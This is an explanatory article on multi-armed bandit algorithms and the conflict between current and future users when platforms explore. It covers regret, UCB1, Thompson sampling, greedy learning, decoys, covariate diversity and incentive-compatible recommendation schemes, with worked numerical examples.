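# Platform exploration and the conflict between current and future users

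## Who pays for exploration and who benefits

Platform exploration means giving some users of an online service an option that looks worse than the best one available, to learn how good it really is. For example, a video service might recommend a clip that almost nobody has watched, or a navigation app might send a driver down a road it has little data on. The user who gets the untried option can expect a slightly worse result than usual. If the option turns out well, the service can offer it to all later users.

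The people made worse off by exploration are often not the people who benefit from it. Should a platform instead give each user whatever looks best at the moment? And why do firms so often do this, even where more exploration would leave their users better off overall?

Computer scientists and economists study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which users arrive one at a time. For each user, an algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a reward, for example 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. Each option has a fixed average reward, which is unknown at the start. The algorithm observes only the reward of the option it picked, so an algorithm that always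 picks the first option gets no information about whether the second is better. Exploitation means picking the option that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploration means picking one that looks worse in order to learn about it.

The problem began with clinical trials. In 1933 William Thompson proposed assigning treatments at random, with each treatment's chance of being assigned equal to the probability that it was the best, given the results so far. *Machine learning applications in drug development* calls this the first bandit algorithm. According to *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, a conventional trial that divides its patients equally among K treatments gives, on average, a share (K−1)/K of them something other than the most effective treatment. Bandit methods aim to gather useful knowledge with less harm to the patients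 in the trial.

### Regret, and some rules for choosing

The usual measure of an algorithm's performance is regret: the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the best option has average reward μ\*, and the option that user t receives has average μ(a_t), then regret over T users is

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the best option succeeds 60% of the time and a platform gives 1,000 users an option that succeeds 50% of the time. The regret is 100 successes. Regret is a sum over users, so it doesn't depend on how the losses are distributed, and a loss of 0.1 for each of 1,000 people counts the same as a loss of 0.5 for each of 200. Slivkins mentions instantaneous regret, which is measured in each round, and the wish to avoid spikes in it, but the standard goal is to minimize the total.

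The greedy algorithm always exploits, giving each user the option that currently looks best, but it can settle permanently on an inferior option.

The crudest exploration algorithms differ in which users they experiment on. An "explore-first" algorithm tries every option a set number of times and then sticks with the apparent winner, so the earliest users bear the burden for everyone else. An "epsilon-greedy" algorithm usually chooses the option that looks best so far but, with some small probability, gives the current user a random one, so the burden falls on users at random. Both are wasteful because they test hopeless options as often as promising ones. Their regret over T users grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, while algorithms that adapt their exploration to the results can limit it to roughly the square root of T. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that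 means a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000.

Two adaptive algorithms recur throughout the subject. UCB, for upper confidence bound, gives each option an optimistic score and picks the highest, so that uncertainty counts in an option's favour. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. Its score is

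$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where t is the number of trials so far across all options and n is the number for this option. An option can win because it has done well, or because the platform has hardly tried it.

Thompson sampling, as the 1933 rule is now called, keeps a probability distribution over each option's true success rate. For each new user, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. So an option's chance of being picked equals the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

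### One choice worked through

Take a platform with two options. A familiar one has succeeded 60 times in 100 trials and a new one 5 times in 10. There have been 110 trials, and the natural logarithm of 110 is about 4.70, so the UCB1 scores are:

- familiar option: 0.60 + √(9.40/100) = 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91
- new option: 0.50 + √(9.40/10) = 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47

UCB1 picks the new option. Going by the averages, this user has a 0.5 chance of success instead of the 0.6 chance with the familiar option, an expected loss of 0.1.

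The score of 1.47 is higher than any possible success rate because Auer and colleagues made the bonus very large. For a given number of trials, the chance that an option's true average lies above its score is at most 1 in t⁴, which here is about 1 in 146 million. They also tried a tighter version, UCB1-TUNED, which did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, although they could not prove a bound on its regret. It gives scores of about 0.71 and 0.84 here, and so makes the same choice. Thompson sampling shows the new option less often. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely for both options, it calculates about a one in four chance that the new one is better, and shows it to about that share of users. The greedy algorithm picks the familiar option and so collects no more data on the new one.

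If the new option's average stays at one half, UCB1 will give it to 48 users in a row before returning to the familiar one, for a total expected loss of 4.8 successes.

In return, the platform gets a guarantee. If the true averages of two options differ by 0.1, the bound that Auer and colleagues proved limits UCB1's expected regret over a million users to about 1,100 successes. A platform that settled on the worse option from the start would lose 100,000. Regret per user can shrink as the number of users grows. But Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, total regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials, so in the general problem some users have to lose out.

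### What one trial is worth to later users

A simpler case shows why this sacrifice can be worthwhile. Suppose the platform knows that one option succeeds 60% of the time, and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for a new option. The first user to try the new option has a 50% chance of success, and so gives up 10 percentage points.

By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, one success raises the new option's expected success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. After a success, later users get the new option and gain 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.067 each, while after a failure they keep the old option and lose nothing. Since each result is equally likely, the trial raises every later user's expected result by half of 0.067, or about 0.033. The trial therefore breaks even with three later users. With 1,000, its expected loss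 is 0.1 successes and its expected gain is about 33.

This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the platform learns nothing after the first trial. If the platform knew the new option's exact rate, it could add 0.08 to each later user's expected result. A single trial achieves about two fifths of that gain.

The calculation also favours exploration by assuming that a new option is as likely to be excellent as dreadful, when on many platforms most new material is poor. If low rates are instead more likely than high ones, with the probability falling steadily to zero at a rate of 1, the expected rate is 1/3 and the first user gives up 0.27. One success raises the expected rate only to 1/2, still below 0.6, so a single trial would not change what later users get. The new option looks better than the old one only after three successes in a row. The platform must therefore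 be willing to disadvantage several users in succession, most likely for nothing, and it needs many more later users to justify doing so. The case for exploration then depends heavily on how many users are still to come and on the assumption that they respond to the option as the first ones did.

A myopic user, who cares only about the present visit, would compare 0.6 with 0.5 and decline the first trial even in the favourable case. A user who planned to come back three times would only break even by going first, and would do better to let somebody else go first and gain 0.033 on every visit, which economists call free-riding. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) describes both motives and concludes that a population of self-interested people may explore too little. Microsoft Research's *Incentivizing information explorers (when they’d really rather exploit)* gives the example of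 a guest who tries an unknown hotel. If it is bad, the guest still has to stay there, and the warning in their review helps only travellers who have not yet booked.

### Where the benefit goes

In the break-even example, exploration resembles an investment if the first user also makes the next three visits and so recovers the loss from the trial. It is closer to a tax if strangers make those visits. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, which may be why discussions of exploration so often fail to distinguish them.

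Recommendation engineers distinguish between user exploration and item exploration. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Google, uses the first term for introducing people to content that is novel to them, and the second for making new or little-seen content discoverable. A music service that plays some jazz to a listener who has only ever chosen rock is exploring the user. The jazz may be famous and known to appeal to jazz lovers, but the service does not know whether this listener will like it. A video service that shows an unknown creator's first clip to a few hundred people is exploring the item. It may already have detailed data on those viewers' tastes, and it shows them the clip to learn how people respond to it.

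One way to tell user exploration from item exploration is to suppose the user will never return. User exploration then has no point, because nobody is left to benefit from what the platform learned, but item exploration is worth as much as before. The user's own long-term interest can therefore justify user exploration, at least for people who stay long enough, while the justification for item exploration has to rest on the interests of others.

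Real recommendations often mix the two kinds of exploration, as when the rock listener gets a jazz track by an unknown band. Regular users also both contribute to item exploration and benefit from it, since they sit through some untested clips and enjoy good ones found through other people's trials. For a heavy user with common tastes, the benefits may well make up for the bad clips. They may not for someone who visits once, or whose tastes are so unusual that other people's trials teach the platform little about what that person would like. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) addresses the concern that some individuals or groups may bear too much of the downside of exploration without getting enough of the upside.

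In an A/B test, a firm divides its users at random between two versions of a service and compares the results. If the firm has no reason to think either version is better, no user gives up an option that looks better at the time, though one group will probably turn out to have had the worse version.

Medicine calls this state of balanced uncertainty equipoise. In this state, a patient can provide information that helps later patients without accepting a lower expected chance of success. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, the statistician Donald Berry (2025) imagines four patients and two treatments, each with a success rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the first treatment succeeds with the first patient and fails with the second. Its expected success rate is then one half, the same as that of the untried treatment, so the third patient has no reason to prefer either.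 But the choice affects the fourth patient, who can expect a success rate of 0.583 if the third tries the untried treatment and 0.55 if the third stays with the first treatment.

Equipoise seldom lasts once data come in, however. Berry objects that trial designers kept assigning patients at random after some treatments had begun to do poorly, and avoided the dilemma by keeping themselves blind to the results. Similarly, if version B is clearly behind after the first week of a fixed two-week A/B test and the firm continues the test, people given B in the second week can expect to be worse off than those given A, for the benefit of others. A test that compares an exploring recommender with one that only exploits may lack equipoise from the first day, because recommending less certain content often lowers engagement in the short term, as Su and colleagues note.

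### Three practical obstacles

Bandit research largely assumes that an algorithm should explore and focuses on how to do so efficiently. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes three practical obstacles for platforms with human users: exploration may be unfair to the current user, it burdens the engineers, and it can conflict with users' own incentives.

The charge that exploration is unfair rests on the fact that some users bear the burden while others benefit. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party's presence imposes on another, because an algorithm would pass over the option that looks best for the present user only to help future users. This description fits item exploration closely but user exploration much less well. How much the unfairness matters also depends on what is at risk. A slightly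 duller video does little harm, but Bird, Barocas and colleagues pointed out in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016) that autonomous experimentation was reaching transport and healthcare, where people have more to lose.

Exploration requires a more complicated algorithm and substantial technical support, a burden that outsiders can easily underestimate. Managers also have to agree to it, and they are hard to persuade because the burden is immediate and the benefits come late. Su and colleagues regard measurement as the main difficulty in deploying exploration, because regular A/B tests often show neutral or even negative effects on engagement and miss the long-term gain. An engineer who proposes exploration may therefore have to ask for extra resources when the test results seem to count against it.

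Users' incentives hinder exploration when a platform can only make recommendations. A video feed can play the next clip automatically, but a shop cannot make its customers buy and review an untried product, and they tend to choose products that are familiar or already have good reviews. Slivkins and colleagues note that a platform can design its recommendations so that self-interested users will follow them even when they involve exploration, though this adds cost and complexity. The greedy algorithm avoids these problems. It is cheaper to build, and it recommends what a self-interested user with the same information would choose.

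## When a platform can learn without exploring on purpose

If the greedy algorithm learned well enough, no user would have to lose out for the sake of later ones. Bandit researchers have mostly assumed that it learns badly. Work since 2017 shows that it can learn well or badly, depending on how much a result for one option reveals about the others and how much users differ.

### A bad start that lasts for ever

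The standard failure can happen with only two options and one trial of each. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option fails its first trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option then has an average of 0, while the worse one's average stays above 0 however badly it does later, because its first success still counts. The greedy algorithm therefore never shows the better option again, and the platform can't detect the mistake from its data.

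A platform that starts with more data can still settle permanently on the worse option. With ten initial trials of each option, the better one will fail all ten only about once in 10,000 times. But *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that permanent failure can occur if the better option does just somewhat worse than its true rate in the initial trials, while the worse option's average stays above that level from then on. When the two options are close in quality, the guaranteed minimum chance of permanent failure falls only with the square root of the number of initial trials, so a hundred times as much data cuts it by a factor of ten. It starts to fall quickly once the number of trials passes roughly one over the square of the gap between the options. For a gap of 0.1, that means about 100 trials of each, which is already a good deal of exploration.

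In Banihashem and colleagues' model, customers arrive one at a time, see the full record of earlier choices and results, pick one of two products and leave. If everyone picks the product with the better average, the customers as a group behave exactly like the greedy algorithm. A platform that only publishes honest reviews can therefore end up with nearly all its customers buying the worse product. Pessimists, who mark down products with few reviews, do no better. Optimists help a lot, even as a small share of customers, because everyone else can see their results. UCB1 is equivalent to a group in which every customer is extremely optimistic.

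Customers who reason perfectly from correct beliefs can also fail to discover a better option. Take the last section's familiar option, with 60 successes in 100 trials, and its new one, with 5 in 10. Their expected success rates differ by about 0.1. This difference will change as results come in, but its average over all possible futures must stay at 0.1, since otherwise people could predict how their own beliefs would change. Customers try the new option only once the difference has fallen to zero or below. If they were certain to try it eventually, the average difference when they first did so would also be zero or below, which contradicts the average of 0.1. So in some futures they never try it, and because the difference cannot exceed 1, those futures have a total probability of at least 0.1. In this example the probability is above 0.9, because a few bad results barely change the success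 rate over 100 trials, even though the new option has about a one in four chance of being better.

### Decoys

In these examples, the platform learns nothing about one option from a result for the other. Platforms usually know something about how options are related, for instance that people who like one crime drama tend to like another. Slivkins and colleagues worked out exactly when such knowledge lets the greedy algorithm succeed. They describe what the platform knows as a list of possible worlds, one of which is the true one. Each world gives an average reward for every option. At each step, the greedy algorithm uses least squares to find the world that best fits the data, then picks the option with the highest average reward in that world.

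Suppose a platform has two videos, A and B, and knows that their success rates match one of these rows:

| World | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| True world | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Decoy | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The platform starts with one trial of each video. With probability 0.3, B fails. A result of 0 is closer to 0.3 than to 0.7, so the decoy world now fits better, and in that world A is the better video. The platform therefore shows A, which succeeds half the time in both worlds. Results for A can't distinguish the two worlds, so the platform keeps showing A forever. The same happens if B succeeds at first but its failures later outnumber its successes. The total chance of getting stuck on A is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, so the expected loss is about 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.086 successes per user, or roughly 86,000 over a million users.

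In general, a decoy is a possible world whose best option is inferior in truth but has the same average reward in both worlds. If f\* gives the true averages and a\* is the truly best option, a decoy f_dec with best option a_dec satisfies

$$f_{dec}(a_{dec}) = f^*(a_{dec}) < f^*(a^*).$$

The outcome changes if the false world gives A a success rate of 0.6, with everything else the same. If B fails its first trial, the platform still switches to A. But A's observed success rate settles around 0.5, which is evidence against the false world, and after 40 to 50 users on average this evidence outweighs B's early failure. The platform then shows B. Another run of failures may make it switch back to A, but A's results will always eventually return it to B.

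Under the property that Slivkins and colleagues call self-identifiability, a platform that knows an inferior option's exact average can tell that the option is inferior. This holds, for example, if the platform knows the sum of two options' success rates, because learning one rate then reveals the other.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that these two cases cover every possibility, at least when the numbers of options and possible worlds are finite. If every inferior option is self-identifiable, the greedy algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of users. Otherwise a decoy exists, and a greedy algorithm that starts with one trial of each option has a positive probability of staying with the decoy's best option forever. For this to happen, the first trials of the other options must resemble the decoy's predictions, and the running average of the decoy's best option must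 stay close to its true value from then on. These two events are independent, and the probability of both can be very small. The proven lower bound on it shrinks exponentially as options are added.

When the greedy algorithm succeeds, its success has little to do with the algorithm itself, because under self-identifiability any algorithm succeeds in the same sense if it stops choosing options that the data have shown to be inferior.

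Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues found them in almost every instance of several standard problems in which all users are alike, including those where rewards are a linear or polynomial function of an option's features. Another of these problems assumes only that similar options have similar rewards. If a platform knows only this about its videos and shows any one mediocre video over and over, the results can never rule out that this video is the best and that other videos get gradually worse the less they resemble it.

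When users differ in ways the platform can observe, the greedy algorithm can succeed or fail. With a linear model, it succeeds if users are varied enough but may fail if they vary in only a few respects. If the platform assumes only that similar users respond similarly to similar options, there are again usually decoys. The algorithm seems to need both varied users and a model simple enough that data from one case helps predict very different ones.

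### How varied users explore for free

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, explained why variety among users helps. In a contextual bandit, the platform sees some facts about each user, called the context, before it chooses an option. Bastani and colleagues represent these facts as a list of numbers X and assume that option i gives an expected reward of X·β_i, with unknown weights β_i. The greedy algorithm estimates the weights by regression and gives each user the option with the highest predicted reward. Because the predictions depend on context, two users who arrive together may get different options, each the better choice for that user according to the current estimates.

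Suppose a news site has two articles and knows one fact about each reader, coded +1 for sports fans and −1 for everyone else. In this model, an article's predicted appeal to one group is the negative of its predicted appeal to the other. If unlucky early results make an article look bad for sports fans, it will look good for everyone else. The site then shows it to them, and their responses correct the mistake.

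The general condition is called covariate diversity. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every list of weights u,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

Here u is the difference between the estimated weights of two options, so the users with Xᵀu ≥ 0 are those who would receive the first option. The matrix inside the brackets measures how many such users there are and how much they vary. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures this in the direction where they vary least. The condition therefore guarantees that, however wrong the current estimates are, each option still reaches enough users of enough different kinds for the regression to correct them. It also implies that each option's share of users is at least λ₀ divided by the square of the greatest possible length of X. If users have two independent traits,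 each equally likely to be +1 or −1, then λ₀ is 1/2 and the squared length is 2, so each option goes to at least a quarter of users.

Bastani and colleagues proved that, with two options and some standard technical assumptions, the greedy algorithm's regret then grows only logarithmically, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Their bound on the regret is proportional to 1/λ₀², so halving the diversity, λ₀, quadruples the bound.

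However, the theorem has a serious gap for recommendation platforms, because it doesn't allow a constant term in the rewards, meaning a part of an option's appeal that is the same for everybody. With such a term, an unlucky start can make an article look worse than its rival for every reader, and then the platform shows it to nobody. Articles and videos differ in overall quality, and much of the purpose of item exploration is to discover those differences.

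Slivkins and colleagues got a positive result for any number of options by assuming instead that one set of weights applies to all of them and that each option's features vary independently from user to user. Every outcome then improves the predictions for every option. But the features must still capture everything that makes an option good.

### Exploring only when the data call for it

A firm seldom knows in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy and switches to deliberate exploration if the greedy phase seems to be failing. After an initial period, it checks the users who have received each option so far. If Σ is the sum of XXᵀ over the users who received a given option, the algorithm switches when, for any option,

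$$\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma) < \frac{\lambda_0 t}{4},$$

where t is the number of users so far. The test asks who received each option, and takes no account of how well they liked it. It can therefore raise the alarm about an option that the platform has stopped showing, even though no new results for that option are coming in.

Bastani and colleagues simulated two options and 10,000 users, 1,000 times in each of four settings. In the two settings with covariate diversity, Greedy-First never switched to exploring, and the plain greedy algorithm did best. In the two without it, Greedy-First switched in only 69 and 139 of the 1,000 runs, but the plain greedy algorithm did very badly on average because in a minority of runs it went wrong and never recovered. Greedy-First had the lowest regret in both, since it explored only in the runs that seemed to need it.

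Greedy-First is less useful if some option is worse than the others for every user. A good algorithm should give such an option to fewer and fewer people, so the test eventually fails and Greedy-First always switches to deliberate exploration. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a manager could then decide whether to explore the option or drop it. On a platform where most new material is poor, the test would fail constantly.

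They also tried the algorithms on four medical datasets. The greedy algorithm did very well on two of them and got stuck on a third. The fourth concerned doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that very few patients need at a high dose. The greedy algorithm had the lowest regret on this dataset, even though it never gave anyone the high dose and so gave every patient who needed it the wrong dose. Learning who needed it would have meant making more mistakes on other patients than the algorithm could make up for before the dataset ended. Regret also counted every wrong dose equally, and Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy algorithm would do poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients counted for more.

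### The evidence from 500 datasets

The largest test is *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2021), which compared practical algorithms on more than 500 datasets. Most were collections of labelled examples, such as medical records with a diagnosis attached. The study treated each possible label as an option and told the algorithm only whether the label it chose was right. RegCB, which favours options with optimistic estimates, as UCB does, performed best overall. The greedy algorithm came a close second and often beat most of the algorithms that explore on purpose.

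This result is more modest than one that Bastani and colleagues quote from an early draft, in which the greedy algorithm outperformed a wide range of others on more than 400 datasets. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, a 2018 preprint, counts statistically significant wins and losses on 330 datasets that were not used to tune the algorithms. The greedy algorithm had 7 more losses than wins against RegCB, but 54 more wins than losses against epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks at random. The ranking was sensitive to details. Coding success and failure as costs of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0 increased the greedy algorithm's deficit against RegCB from 7 to 64. The greedy algorithm did best on "easy" datasets, where an ordinary classifier trained on all the right answers would make few errors.

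These datasets leave out much of what makes exploration necessary on a platform. Bietti and colleagues shuffled fixed collections of examples, so tastes never changed, and they acknowledge that this avoids a difficulty of real settings. The set of labels was also complete from the start, whereas a video service receives new clips all the time. Finally, a label such as a diagnosis applies to many similar cases, so the features predict it well. Two clips of the same length on the same subject, however, may differ greatly in quality.

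The greedy algorithm has another drawback that its score doesn't reflect. Engineers can use old records to estimate how a new recommender would have performed, but only if the old one sometimes chose differently for similar users, with known probabilities. The greedy algorithm always makes the choice that looks best, so Bietti and colleagues warn that its records are unsuitable for these estimates. A firm that never explores may have to test each new recommender on live users.

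Even so, the benchmark suggests that not every learning system needs randomness. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes from the greedy algorithm's success that trying random actions is not always desirable, especially in industry, where it is often costly and seems to add little.

### Where the conflict remains

A very large number of options can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Banihashem and colleagues cite work by Bayati and co-authors in which the greedy algorithm's regret per user shrinks towards zero, provided that many options are nearly as good as the best. This happens, for example, when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are many more options than the square root of the number of users. For a million users, that means well over 1,000 options. Even among 1,000, about ten would have success rates above 99%, so the algorithm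 can discard several good ones through bad luck and still settle on another. In the last section's less favourable example, where the probability of a success rate falls steadily as the rate rises and reaches zero at 1, 1,000 options would most likely include none above 99%.

All of these results also assume some initial data. The greedy algorithm needs at least one trial to form an estimate, and many of the guarantees assume at least one trial of every option. For a fixed set of options, the burden on the users who receive those trials is small and soon over. Where new items arrive every day, the need for trials never ends, and the greedy algorithm won't run them unless it is made to. If new clips succeed a third of the time on average and the current favourite succeeds 60% of the time, the algorithm won't show anyone a new clip unless the clip's features make it look exceptional.

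The interests of present and future users therefore do conflict on services such as video platforms and online shops, where new items keep arriving and data on one item is little help in predicting how users will respond to another. The conflict is weak where the options are stable, the users are varied, and a simple model predicts well who will like what. For example, a site that chooses among a few page layouts for visitors with different habits may learn all it needs by showing each visitor the layout predicted to suit them best.

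A firm may also accept some risk of getting stuck. Suppose a greedy algorithm has a 1% chance of settling on an option that succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the best one. Over a million users the expected loss is 1,000 successes, close to the limit of about 1,100 that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 with the same gap. A firm that makes thousands of such choices can tolerate the few failures. With ten million users, though, the greedy algorithm's expected loss rises to 10,000, while the limit for UCB1 rises only to about 1,300. The loss is also uneven in a way the firm's average doesn't show, because all of it falls in the 1% of cases where every later user gets the worse option.

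## How a platform can get self-interested users to explore

A platform usually has to explore on purpose when new items keep arriving. If it can only recommend, as with a navigation app or a restaurant guide, its exploration depends on users who may ignore advice they suspect is an experiment.

The platform's one advantage over each user is that it has seen the results of earlier choices. This lets it give advice that a self-interested user does best to follow, even though some of the advice is to explore. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) sets out the model on which most later work builds and derives the best policy for two options.

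### The condition that advice has to meet

In this model, users arrive one at a time, make one choice and never return. Each option has a fixed value that nobody knows at the start, and a single trial reveals it exactly. The platform and the users begin with the same beliefs about the possible values, called a common prior. Each user knows their place in the queue and the platform's rule for giving advice, but does not see what earlier users chose or received. The platform privately recommends an option to each user, who then takes whichever option has the highest expected value given that recommendation.

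Advice is incentive-compatible if following it is in the user's own interest. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, write the condition for user t as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\sigma_t} - R_a \mid \sigma_t, \pi, t, \mathcal{E}_{t-1}\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } a,$$

where σ_t is the recommended option, R the value of an option, π the platform's rule, and 𝓔_{t−1} the event that all earlier users followed their advice. The condition concerns an average over all the situations in which this user would get this advice. The recommended option has to be at least as good as any other on that average, but it can be worse in some of the situations, and in those the platform can explore.

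The platform gains nothing here by sending more than a recommendation. For any message, it can work out which option the user would choose after reading it, and recommend that option instead.

### Two options worked through

Chakarov and colleagues give an example with two options. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so its expected value is 0.5. Option 2 is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.4. Users would choose Option 1 without advice, so it is the default option.

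User 1 takes option 1 because the platform has no information yet that could change that choice. The platform then learns the value of option 1.

If option 1 was worth 0.8 or less, the platform recommends option 2 to user 2. User 2 can infer only that option 1 is worth between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. Option 2 is also worth 0.4 on average, so user 2 has no reason to refuse. If option 1 was worth more than 0.8, the platform recommends it, and user 2 accepts.

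By the time user 3 arrives, the platform has usually seen both values and recommends the better option. In the remaining cases, where option 1 is worth more than 0.8, it sends user 3 to the untested option 2. Option 2 is then worth 0.4 in expectation and option 1 averages 0.9, but user 3 can't tell these cases from those where the platform recommends option 2 because it is known to be better. The platform recommends option 2 to user 3 with probability 0.52, of which 0.2 is exploration and 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4) comes from cases where user 2 found option 2 to be worth 1. Averaged over all the cases where the platform recommends it, option 2 is worth 0.77 and option 1 is worth 0.59, so user 3 follows the recommendation. From user 4 onwards, the platform knows both values and always recommends the better option.

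Chakarov and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.799 in the appendix where they check this scheme. At exactly 0.8, user 2 is indifferent, so the scheme works only if user 2 breaks the tie in the platform's favour. At 0.799, option 2 is better by 0.0005 on average, so a user who cares only about the expected result will choose it.

### Who pays in the example

A greedy platform would try option 2 only if option 1 proved to be worth less than 0.4. The expected results are:

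| User | With the scheme | With a greedy platform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.628 | −0.036 |
| 4 and later | 0.7 | 0.628 | +0.072 |

The scheme's figures come from these sums:

- user 2: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5
- user 3: 0.8 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.592
- later users: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

On the greedy platform, user 2 gets 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58, and every later user gets 0.4 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.628. The payoff never rises above 0.628 because nobody tries option 2 when option 1 is worth more than 0.4.

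Compared with the greedy platform, users 2 and 3 together lose 0.116 under the scheme, and each later user gains 0.072. The scheme's total is therefore lower than the greedy platform's with four users (2.292 versus 2.336) but higher with five (2.992 versus 2.964).

User 2's loss comes entirely from the 40% of cases where option 1 is worth between 0.4 and 0.8. In those cases, user 2 gives up an average of 0.6 for an expected 0.4. User 2 would refuse if they saw option 1's result, so they follow the recommendation only because the platform hides it. They still do no worse than without a platform, since the default option also has an expected value of 0.5. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, regard this as a guarantee of fairness, but whether it is fair for a platform to use hidden knowledge this way is debatable.

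Most of the benefit comes from user 2's exploration. User 3 explores only when option 1 is already excellent. This lowers user 3's result by 0.1 on average and adds 0.008 to each later user's result, so it raises the total only if at least 13 more users follow. If the platform expected only five users, skipping user 3's exploration would raise their total from 2.992 to 3.076.

A platform that could choose for its users would give the first one option 2. If that proved to be worth 1, everyone later would take it too, and if not, they would take option 1. The first user would expect 0.4 and each later user 0.7. The scheme falls short of this by a total of 0.208 for any group of three or more users, so the shortfall per user approaches zero as the group grows. According to a Microsoft summary of work by Kremer and colleagues, welfare under their best policy also approaches what a platform could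 achieve if it didn't have to persuade anyone, as the number of users grows.

### When no advice can work

The scheme works only if option 1 might have turned out badly. Suppose instead that option 1 were always worth between 0.5 and 1. Its value would then always exceed option 2's average of 0.4, so no advice could get users to try option 2, however the platform grouped the cases. Yet option 2 would still be better 40% of the time, and finding out which option is better would raise every later user's expected result by 0.1.

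Sellke and Slivkins (2020) proved in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that a platform can get users to try a given option if and only if every other option has some chance of being worse than the given option's expected value. The result holds when the options' values are independent of one another, under mild technical assumptions.

### Hiding exploration among ordinary recommendations

One trial is rarely enough to judge an option, because a good restaurant can have a bad night. Mansour and colleagues handled this noise by hiding a little exploration among many ordinary recommendations. The platform first collects some results for the default option. After that, it explores with a small probability ε for each user, and otherwise recommends whatever looks best. A user told to "try the new place" can't tell whether the platform is exploring, but knows that it usually gives this advice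 because the new place looks best.

Everything depends on keeping ε small enough. Let G be the amount by which option 2 looks better than option 1 on the platform's evidence, which is negative if option 2 looks worse. As Slivkins shows, users will follow all the advice if

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\left[G \cdot \mathbf{1}\{G > 0\}\right],$$

where the expectation is the average of G with negative cases counted as zero. It measures how much good news about option 2 the platform can expect to have, and exploration uses up part of the trust that such news creates.

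In the example, G after one trial of option 1 is 0.4 minus that option's value, and the average is 0.08. Under the formula, the platform can therefore explore with about one user in 38. The rule is cautious and works for any prior and any way of exploring. If exploring here just means recommending option 2, a direct calculation shows that users would still follow the recommendation for any ε below 4/9.

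When the platform explores, it can use any bandit algorithm to choose the option, so engineers can make an existing algorithm incentive-compatible. The algorithm then learns more slowly because it directs only a fraction ε of the choices. If the platform explores with one user in 38, the bound on regret, excluding the initial trials, rises by a factor of about six for an algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of users. For an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically, the factor can approach 38.

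Mansour and colleagues also show that the method works when the platform knows something about each user, and when it wants to learn something other than which option is best. For example, a regulator might want to identify the worst products to ban them, although users would never choose to spend time on those.

### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins asked how much performance a platform has to give up so that its users will obey. They found that Thompson sampling becomes incentive-compatible without any modification once the platform has enough initial results for every option. The number of results it needs for each option is

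$$N = \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

C is a constant. Each ordered pair of options has an average amount by which the first beats the second, counting zero when it doesn't. The smallest of these averages is ε, which no longer means a probability of exploring. The smallest chance that any one option has of being the best is δ. In the running example, option 2 beats option 1 with probability 0.4, and by 0.5 on average when it does, so ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.4. A new option that could beat the familiar one by only half as much on average would need about four times as many initial results.

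With this much data, Thompson sampling recommends an option mostly when the evidence favours it, so the recommendation is enough to outweigh a user's initial doubts about that option. If all the options have the same expected value at the start, users will follow Thompson sampling from the first round.

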